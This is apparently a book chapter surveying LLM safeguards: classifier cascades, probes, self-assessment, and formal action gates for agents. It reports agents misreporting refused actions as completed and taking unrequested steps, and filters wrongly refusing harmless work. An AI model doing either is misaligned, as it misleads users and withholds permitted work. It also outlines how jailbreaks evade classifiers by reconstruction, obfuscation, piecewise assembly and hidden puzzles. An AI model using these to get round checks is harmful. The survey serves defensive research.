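The emphasis on universal jailbreaks rests on the assumption that the danger comes from someone without training, who needs correct, detailed help at many successive steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. With a 60% chance at each step, the chance of full detail at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which they were not. More than 30 of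 the reported attacks got at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. An attacker can also retry a failed step.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two classes of attack that beat the first generation of classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request among harmless material for the model to reassemble. Obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could recognise the harm without seeing the question. Both exploit the fact that each classifier checks only one side of the conversation.

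The second generation, which Anthropic published in January 2026, therefore began with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring as the answer is generated, taking the prompt into account. An answer such as "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about flour or nerve agent, and the prompt usually makes clear which. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious successful attacks per attempt, but it took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair.

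Cunningham and colleagues then split the work between two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. Since a false alarm at the first stage costs only computing time, the first threshold can be very low. In their system, the small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the total is about

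1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Newer, more efficient models reduced the computation further, to less than a fifth of what the original exchange classifier needed. The weakness of this arrangement is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second.

By this point the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very small detector that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. If a is the list of activations at the current token, the probe computes

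probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, w · a is the weighted sum of the activations, b is another learned number, and σ turns the result into a probability. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

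The probe has to score every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score on the opening towards 50%, since half of the examples that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise the score only if later tokens show harm. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.

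On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

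Because the first stage uses almost no computing, the computing needed per exchange falls about eightfold, from about 0.43 to about 0.055. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the model's computing.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
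| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

### Five hundred refusals in a million

The final system refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the month beginning 1 December 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline is the 0.38 percentage points from early 2025, when the rule, the model and the sample were all different. The like-for-like figure for the old design is 0.073%, so the refusal rate fell by about a third, a smaller improvement than the one in cost.

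At 0.05%, a million harmless exchanges produce 500 refusals. How many of a system's blocks are mistakes depends on how rare real violations are. Let h be the share of exchanges that really break the rule, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Then

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + c × h]

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks would be mistakes. If it blocked 0.38% of harmless exchanges instead, it would make about 3,800 mistaken blocks, or 98% of the total. At either rate, an operator who treated every block as proof of bad intent would mostly be accusing innocent people.

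Those people are also unlikely to be a random sample of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If one exchange in 100 concerned chemistry or biology, and all 500 false alarms fell there, scientists and students would have 5% of those exchanges refused.

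Anthropic seems to have met this problem with a later model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. No threshold can satisfy everyone in those fields, because a researcher developing a medicine and an attacker building a weapon may need the same answer.

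### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final second-generation system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which they define as a single attack that gets the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One attack, which took 30 hours to develop, did get answers to more than five of the eight questions at that level. Cunningham and colleagues call it a high-risk vulnerability. Elsewhere in the paper they define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target queries, and this attack seems to meet that definition. The difference between seven answers and eight might not matter much to someone who wanted them.

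The numbers are also too small to rank the systems in the table with confidence. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system's results are statistically indistinguishable from the exchange classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

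Failing to find a universal jailbreak does not show that none exists. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks became a political matter in 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. IT Brief UK reported that Anthropic believed officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only a few simple, already known software flaws, and that testers had found no universal jailbreak. When the models returned, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5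 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A separate classifier makes this kind of repair possible, but the 99% figure applies only to an attack the developers already knew about.

### An output filter that blocked too much

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a very different output filter in *SoK*, a systematic review of prompt security that compared nine defences against 20 attacks. On six models that they could access only through an API, the filter lowered the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of any defence they could use on those models, but it also severely impaired the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

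| Test on harmless tasks | Change with the output filter |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | −60.6 points, from 89.2% |
| FollowBench, which tests requests with several constraints | −71.5 points |
| IFEval, which tests checkable instructions | −54.1 points |
| Refusals on multiple-choice questions | +68.0 points |
| Refusals on open-ended tasks | +29.5 points |

This filter checks whether an answer resembles a refusal, then searches it for banned phrases and replaces any answer it flags with a stock refusal. It uses no learned judge. Hong and colleagues blame this design for the damage. A list of phrases can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a harmless one that uses the same words. The companion input filter in their study, for example, removes words such as "bomb" and "kill", which also appear in questions about history and first aid.

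Much of the filter's apparent success could have come from blocking answers indiscriminately. A program that discarded 68% of all answers at random would cut a 26.5% attack success rate to about 8.5%.

Whether a filter is a learned classifier or a phrase list does not by itself determine how precise it is. Anthropic's prototype, a learned classifier, refused 44% of ordinary traffic. It became usable after its developers added many more examples of allowed content and used harmless conversations to set its thresholds. The filter in the review had no such adjustment. Anthropic's rule was also much narrower, covering a few kinds of weapon, while Hong and colleagues drew their forbidden requests from three general safety benchmarks. The models, attacks and graders differed too, so the scores of 2.7% and 4.4% are not comparable.

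### What a filter may be unable to see

Better training data can reduce a classifier's mistakes, but some theorists argue that filtering has limits that no amount of data will remove. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made two such arguments in *LLM Censorship* that apply directly to output classifiers.

The first concerns disguised answers. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, and the filter receives only the result. For any harmless text and any forbidden text, some transformation turns the forbidden one into the harmless one. If the user may know how to reverse it, any harmless text could be carrying forbidden content. A filter that must guarantee that no forbidden content gets through would therefore have to block everything, so the only consistent policies are to allow all outputs or none.

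The argument assumes that the filter has to rule out every possible disguise, but a real filter only has to judge which are likely. It also assumes that the model carries out any transformation flawlessly, which real models don't. Cunningham and colleagues found that two disguising attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Attackers who use these disguises therefore get less accurate answers, though the gap between the two figures suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others.

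Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is that a user can get forbidden content without disguising it, by asking for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combining them afterwards. For example, a homework assistant that must never write a student's essay may still be allowed to suggest an outline and to improve a single paragraph, and a patient student can get an essay that way. Each answer obeys the rule, so a filter that checks answers one at a time should let all of them through.

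Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this method also has a practical limit, because the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. For example, someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters would already know the text. The method is therefore most useful to people with some expertise and least useful to the novices Anthropic had in mind in its tests.

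Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts, and it relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The standard puzzle asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means starting with r, squaring it t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, ten squarings give 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When n is the product of two enormous primes, only the puzzle's creator can take the shortcut. Everyone else, on the standard assumption, has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

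Ball and colleagues consider a prompt that hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The proof constructs a model specifically to find and solve these puzzles and follow the requests inside. It shows that there are models that no such filter can protect, but not that any existing model is one of them.

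A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that use more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues construct a malicious model and a matching definition of harm, so that detecting the danger in an answer takes more computation than any efficient filter can perform. They have in mind cases such as a complex business plan whose harm emerges only when somebody carries it out. They accept that filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a known poison are closer to that case, since an expert can recognise them by reading them.

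Ball and colleagues defend their artificial constructions by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked contrived have later led to real thefts. In 2016 an attacker exploited such a weakness to steal more than $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. These thefts are a good reason not to guarantee that a classifier will work, but they can't be used to estimate how often a particular classifier will fail.

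Checking the whole exchange answers some of these objections. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict proof about disguised outputs doesn't apply to a filter that receives both the input and the output, because the prompt may contain the instructions for the disguise. But their argument about combining pieces still applies, since an exchange classifier checks one conversation at a time. They recommend treating this as a security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what each user does over time. Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs also still applies, because the filter in that theorem already receives the prompt.

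Probes are a more interesting reply to Ball and colleagues' results, which apply to filters that cannot see inside the model. A model that solves a hidden puzzle must represent the solution somewhere in its activations, where a probe might detect it. Nobody has proved that a probe would detect it, and Glukhov and colleagues doubt it would be easy to guarantee that such a method works consistently.

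Another way to avoid a weak judge is to have the model judge itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers added a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. The judge is then as capable as the model, and the check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest.

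The assessment comes after the reply, so it can't stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. A 1% false-alarm rate would also be too high for blocking, since it would mean refusing 10,000 out of a million harmless exchanges. The assessment is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

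## Gates on the actions of agents

An agent's actions are often easier to judge than text, because an output classifier has to estimate what a text means. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as `pay(invoice=118, amount=400)`. An action gate checks each call before it runs. Like the mask in constrained decoding, it can apply a formal rule exactly.

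### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the outdoor shop has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices, and the agent must never pay an invoice before a manager approves it. When the model proposes to pay invoice 118, the software holds the call while the gate checks it:

1. The gate reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. It adds the call provisionally to the record of what the agent has done so far.
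3. It tests the extended record against every rule.
4. If the record passes, the call runs and its result joins the record. If not, the call doesn't run.

In symbols, the gate is a function G(h, a) that equals 1 if action a is acceptable after history h, and 0 otherwise. If A(h) is the set of actions that the tools offer, the agent can carry out only

A′(h) = all a in A(h) for which G(h, a) = 1

If the agent chooses from a fixed menu, the gate can remove forbidden options before the agent chooses, as a mask does with tokens. If the agent writes its calls freely, the gate rejects forbidden calls and usually returns a message such as "Invoice 118 has no approval", so that the model can try something else. A gate can also wait for a person's decision, warn the agent but allow the call if the agent repeats it, or end the run.

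When a gate refuses a tool call, the call doesn't run, whatever led the model to propose it, including hostile text on a web page. But this guarantee holds only if every route to the tools passes through the gate, and it covers only the actions that the gate's rules prohibit. For example, an agent that can't pay invoice 118 may still be able to email the supplier and promise payment tomorrow.

### Rules that a partial history can settle

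A gate is applied when only part of the run has happened. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) allows three verdicts on this partial history: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. "Violated" means that nothing the agent does later could bring the run back into compliance.

A gate can enforce the rule "never pay before approval" by checking each proposed payment and refusing any that lacks approval, because a single unapproved payment breaks the rule permanently. The rule "eventually close the file" can't be permanently broken while the run continues, because the agent might still close the file on its next step.

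A gate doesn't have to reread the whole record each time. It can rewrite each rule into whatever remains of it, a technique called progression. "Always p" becomes "p now, and always p afterwards", while "eventually p" becomes "p now, or else eventually p afterwards". For a single invoice, two of the shop's rules would change like this:

| Next event | "No payment until approval" | "Eventually pay" |
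|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the supplier | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Manager approves | Satisfied | Unchanged |
| Agent pays without approval | Violated | Satisfied |

A bad prefix is a history that no continuation can repair. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) classifies a rule as enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix. However, a gate can guarantee a rule only if every run that breaks it contains a bad prefix. The rule "Get approval before paying, and close the file afterwards" has bad prefixes, but a gate can enforce only the first half.

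Rules that meet the stronger condition are called safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to Basin's (2012) summary of the result, a mechanism can enforce only safety properties this way.

Developers can often turn an unenforceable rule into an enforceable one. If finishing the run is itself an action that the gate controls, "don't finish while a file is open" is a safety property. So is "close the file within five calls", since after four other calls the gate can block every call except the one that closes the file. A gate can't enforce "within five minutes" this way, because it can't stop time from passing.

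None of these changes lets a gate make the agent act, and an agent that keeps proposing the wrong call will eventually run out of time or money. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed more powerful monitors, which can end a program, suppress a single action or insert one of their own. A monitor that inserts a missing "close file" call can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. But inserting a payment is riskier, and a gate that did so would be doing part of the agent's job.

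The verdicts also depend on recognising events correctly. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly declares a rule violated or satisfied, provided it has perfect labels for what happened at each step. The label is exact when approval is a field in the shop's database, but when approval is a sentence in an email, a model has to interpret it and the guarantee no longer holds.

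It helps to have a model label the events and ordinary code track their order. In three simulated environments, small models used this way found violations more accurately than the largest models judging whole logs. In a separate test on artificial logs, smaller models had to judge whether event B had followed event A. Their accuracy began to fall when the two were about ten steps apart and dropped almost to chance at longer distances. Frontier models handled that rule, but their accuracy fell on a more complicated one.

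Alamdari and colleagues also tried to act before a violation was certain. Their system sampled possible continuations up to three steps ahead and, if the risk looked too high, drew new answers, added a reminder to the prompt or switched to a more cautious version of the model. At least one of these measures reduced violations in every combination of model and environment. A forecast from samples can miss a violation, so this method reduces the risk but cannot guarantee compliance.

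### The same rule as text and as a gate

A gate adds little if the agent would have obeyed the written rule anyway. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It kept the model, the tasks, the action limit and the evidence of past failures the same, and changed only whether a rule drawn from that evidence reached the agent as text or as a gate.

One environment was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Some of its tasks require the agent to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the run immediately. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has 15 steps to buy a suitable product. The rules for WebShop included bans on repeating actions that had achieved nothing.

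| | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld runs with a violation | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop runs with a violation | 40% | 39% | 1% |
| Change in ScienceWorld score, out of 100 | – | −0.15 | +10.15 |
| Change in WebShop score, out of 100 | – | +0.1 to +3.3 | +8.0 |

The fall to 0% and 1% is less impressive than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues counted violations by running the gate's own code over the finished runs. A working gate was therefore bound to score close to zero, like the toxicity filter that shared its definition with the benchmark. The count also covered only the rules under study. With the full set of rules, the checker found 78 more violations in the gated ScienceWorld runs, all from repeated "look around" actions, which broke a rule that was the same in every condition.

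The other results are better evidence. Putting the correct rule in the prompt had almost no effect on violations, and nothing about the checker guaranteed that result. The task scores come from the benchmarks, not from the gate, and only the gate clearly raised them. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the gate's advantage over text on ScienceWorld runs from about 1 to 20 points.

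When the gate refused a call, the agent received the exact rule in its next prompt and had two more tries. It corrected itself 88% of the time on WebShop but only 35% on ScienceWorld, so losing track of the rule in a long prompt wasn't the only problem. In a further ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, returning a message without blocking raised the score by 5.7 points but left some violations. Blocking with a message removed them and raised the score by 8.6 points, so the message seems to help the agent choose a better action.

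The gate also led to higher scores than the written rule on two other models, though for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, the difference could be due to chance. Both models scored lower with the written rule than with no added rule. None of the three models is close to the frontier, and stronger models may follow written rules more often.

### Learning rules from past runs

Zhao and colleagues had a language model write the rules. The model picks from six templates, such as "A must come before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details rather than writing free-form code. A fixed program then turns the result into a gate.

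In an early WebShop test, the model received only failed runs, and the resulting rules wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful ones. Successful and failed runs have many actions in common, so a rule that describes failure may describe success just as well. Zhao and colleagues then supplied both kinds of run and tested each proposed gate on recorded runs before using it. A gate passes if it

- blocks something in at least 30% of the failed runs;
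- blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful and partly successful runs;
- has a block rate of at most 10% in the successful runs.

Replaying recorded actions through a gate needs no new model calls, because the gate is ordinary code and will make the same decision on a recorded action every time. On runs held back for testing, harmful blocking was 6.5% for the gates that passed this replay test and 23.1% for those that failed. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so some harm will appear only in live use.

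The method often finds no usable rule. It produced gates for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types, mostly because the candidate gates it rejected blocked nothing in the failed runs. The method also offers no protection until it has learned a rule. When an agent started WebShop with no gates and learned them over 100 tasks, 13% of its runs contained a violation, compared with 31% for an agent that learned nothing and 35% for one that wrote itself lessons in text.

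Running the gate's code takes almost no compute, but each refusal makes the model plan again. On ScienceWorld, the gated agent used about 85,000 tokens per task, nearly twice as many as ReAct, a standard agent design. On WebShop, where the rules cut out pointless repetition, it used about 19,000 tokens compared with ReAct's 33,000.

### One specification for gating and training

A formal rule can also produce a score for training. Elkoussy and Perez showed this in July 2026 by using one set of rules both as a gate and as a reward. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

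C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, such as repeating a step until a total reaches a target, or sending odd and even numbers to different tools. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models without a gate and with each of two kinds of gate. The warning gate blocked a bad call and returned the reason, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it exactly. The strict gate still blocked the repeated call, and it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

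| Model | No gate | Warning gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly reduced it for the two that had scored highest without a gate. The strict gate did a little worse on average than no gate. Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst setting for four models, although their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

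A stricter gate can lower compliance because many of the rules require the agent to do something. As Schneider described, a gate can refuse a wrong call but can't make a missing one. Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight, and when the gate ends a run partway, the agent hasn't made all the calls those rules require.

In the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the right answer, and a quarter from similarity to a correct run. On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two procedures left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the model had learned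 more than a set of fixed sequences. It still got every task wrong in the category that combined nested loops with branching.

These results don't show whether training or gating works better, because the two were tested on different models. The training reward also included the right answer, which a gate never supplies, so the rise in accuracy can't be attributed to the rules alone. An obvious next experiment is to put the warning gate in front of the trained model. A well-trained agent should cause fewer refusals, and the gate could catch many of the remaining violations.

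### Turning written instructions into checks

Many software teams write rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md, which the agents read as part of their prompt. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically converts these files into executable checks. Some checks intercept commands before they run, so an agent that tries a forbidden build command gets an error message and the text of the rule. Others inspect the code the agent has written or the connections between its modules. A language model judges whether the agent has followed rules that code can't check, but it can only issue warnings.

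Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The projects were older than AGENTS.md files, so a language model wrote one for each project from its documentation and settings. One comparison agent had only the file in its prompt. Another also received written criticism from a second model. The critic and ContextCov could each send work back up to five times.

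| | File in prompt | With a model as critic | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bug fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Bug fixed with no violations | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |

The first row has the same weakness as MetaAct's violation rates, because its counts come from ContextCov's own checks. When the critic model reviewed the final code, it found no problems in 30.1% of ContextCov's results and 29.2% of those from the agent with only the file, nearly the same share. Sharma suggests that the critic was flagging other things, such as style. The gain in fixed bugs, which doesn't depend on the checks or the critic, is small but statistically significant. It suggests that following a project's rules didn't hinder the work.

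Translating prose into code also produces mistakes. Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code and had people review a sample of 384 reported violations, of which about 83% were genuine. The system interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm, whereas an undetected violation stays in the code. That is reasonable if a developer is available, but a false alarm may leave an agent stuck when it is working alone overnight.

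### When the gate's own record is wrong

A gate can enforce a rule about order only as reliably as it records what has happened. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured the effect of such a record when the agent only reads it and when a gate enforces it. The agent managed a ten-step purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one partway through, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A run counted as a success only if the agent handled every step correctly.

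| What the agent had (Qwen3-235B) | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction and a gate | 98% | 95% |

In one run, the agent repeated a step after noting that the checklist marked it as done. The gate depends little on the agent's judgement, since a dummy program that attempted every request scored 99% with the gate in place. Reasoning before each turn removed most of the gap, and the difference between instructions and the gate was then no longer statistically significant. Without reasoning, that difference also lost significance under a more lenient scoring rule, which ignored booking codes that the agent cited while declining to act.

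The gate marks a step as done only when it has a receipt for the work, so the agent can't advance the record by claiming to have finished. But a language model builds the list of steps and prerequisites from the user's plan and revises it when the plan changes. It extracted the original prerequisites with at least 99.5% accuracy, but accuracy for prerequisites that changed midway ranged from 81% to 98%, depending on the model and the task. In ten sets of runs with Qwen3-235B, the gated agent missed 68 steps it should have carried out. In 35 of those cases, the gate had wrongly treated an available step as blocked, and the agent had no way to override it.

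Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the record. With an average of 0.8 errors per run, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with 1.9 errors it fell to 41%. When another model reworded the users' requests, accuracy in matching requests to steps fell only from 100% to about 98%, but this reduced the gate's success rate from 100% to 78%. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

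Even a correct record doesn't show what the user wants. When the user asked for a step that wasn't ready, a smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes carried out all the missing prerequisites unasked and then the step itself. The gate allowed each call because each was permissible when the agent made it. A stricter gate that also refused anything the user hadn't requested raised success from 88% to 96%.

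Whether a gate helps depends on the kind of mistake an agent makes. On a test of airline customer service, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It changed nothing for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the policy. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from ordinary text that a planned task is due, one version of the gate refused about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The model's score fell to 55%, below the 63% it achieved with no help.

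### Violations the agent can't recognise

In other cases the agent breaks a rule because it lacks information it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files has a harmless name but contains salary guidance that only the personnel department and managers may read. Nothing the assistant can see reveals this, so it shares all three.

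Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. When the prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, they committed a violation in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. Adding the company's general policies to the prompt reduced the overall rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the policies, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

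Their gate, Sentinel, has a map of the company's people, documents and permissions. For each outgoing action, it makes a temporary copy of the map, adds the proposed flow of information and checks the result against seven rules. It also keeps a record of what the agent has read. If the agent opens a confidential report and later tries to email a summary to an outside partner, the gate blocks the email, even though the agent was allowed to read the report. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the runs correctly. It caught 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms, while a filter that could examine only visible text caught 122.

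The comparison with prompting is uneven, because the prompt contained only the policies, while the gate also had the facts needed to apply them. A model with access to the same map might have done much better. The experiment clearly shows that missing information was a large part of the problem. Wu and Gong also applied the gate only to finished runs, so they measured whether it would have blocked an action but not how the agent would have responded.

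The gate has the same problem when its own facts are missing. In tests built from the benchmark's intended violations, Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the map at random. The gate caught an average of 87% of the violations with 90% of the entries left, and 52% with half of them left. Removing the labels that show whether people and documents are internal or external reduced detection to 40%. A company that wants such a gate therefore needs accurate records before it works on sophisticated rules.

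### What a refusal leaves behind

Wrongful refusals add up over a long task, just as violations do. If a gate wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate calls, a task with 50 legitimate calls has a 22% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Adding rules makes this worse, because an action must pass every rule. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 ScienceWorld rules, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 51% if the rules overlapped. In more than a third of those runs, the gate blocked over half of the agent's actions.

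A refusal can also mislead the user. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent reported 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. It had written its reply before it learned of the refusal. Notifying the agent within the same turn eliminated these false reports and didn't reduce the success rate.

More serious harm can come from stopping partway through a transaction. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer's card and then tries to create the order, but the gate blocks it because the delivery address needs approval. The gate has applied the rule correctly, but the customer has paid and has no order. Ending the run there would be worse, because the agent couldn't issue a refund. Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking an action or ending a run can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or ask a person,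 depending on the task.

The shop could avoid this particular problem by checking the address before the charge, or by combining the charge and the order into one action that the gate accepts or refuses as a whole. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the gate has to make its checks before the first of them. Elkoussy and Perez tested their gates only on arithmetic tools, where an interrupted run leaves nothing to repair, so their compliance scores don't account for the repairs that other interrupted runs may need.

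## How to design a fair comparison

Many comparisons of prompting, training and output control change more than the method. The dispute over constrained decoding was largely about whether the prompt stayed the same. MetaAct could compare a written rule with a gate because both were based on the same evidence of past failures. Comparing all three methods requires holding many more factors constant.

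Suppose the owner of the outdoor shop widens the Norvik rule so that the assistant must not send customers to the rival shop by name or by description. A search for the string "Norvik" can now enforce only part of the rule, because it misses descriptions such as "the big boot shop by the station".

### Fixing the rule, the model and the data

Before building anything, the testers write down what counts as a violation, including borderline cases. One such case is whether the assistant may repeat the name "Norvik" while declining to tell a customer if Norvik's boots are any good. If the testers settled these cases after seeing the results, they could do so in a way that decided which method won. Two people separately label a sample of answers, and the testers revise the wording until the labels mostly agree.

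How evaluators interpret a rule can matter as much as which method they test. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automatically turned written company policies into gates for customer-service agents. In a simulated airline, the agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed data if the policy was read as requiring the customer to confirm each change separately, and in 36.8% if one "yes" could cover several announced changes.

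Every version of the assistant uses the same base model, sampling settings, tools and surrounding software. The testers divide the requests into a development set for building the versions and a test set that nobody looks at until the versions are final. Both sets need questions likely to make the model break the rule, ordinary questions, and harmless questions that a crude method might refuse, such as "Do you deliver to Narvik?" (a town in Norway). Dividing the data by situation rather than by sentence helps keep rewordings of development questions out of the test set.

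### Which versions to compare

The shop can switch each of the three methods on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

| | Without output control | With output control |
|---|---|---|
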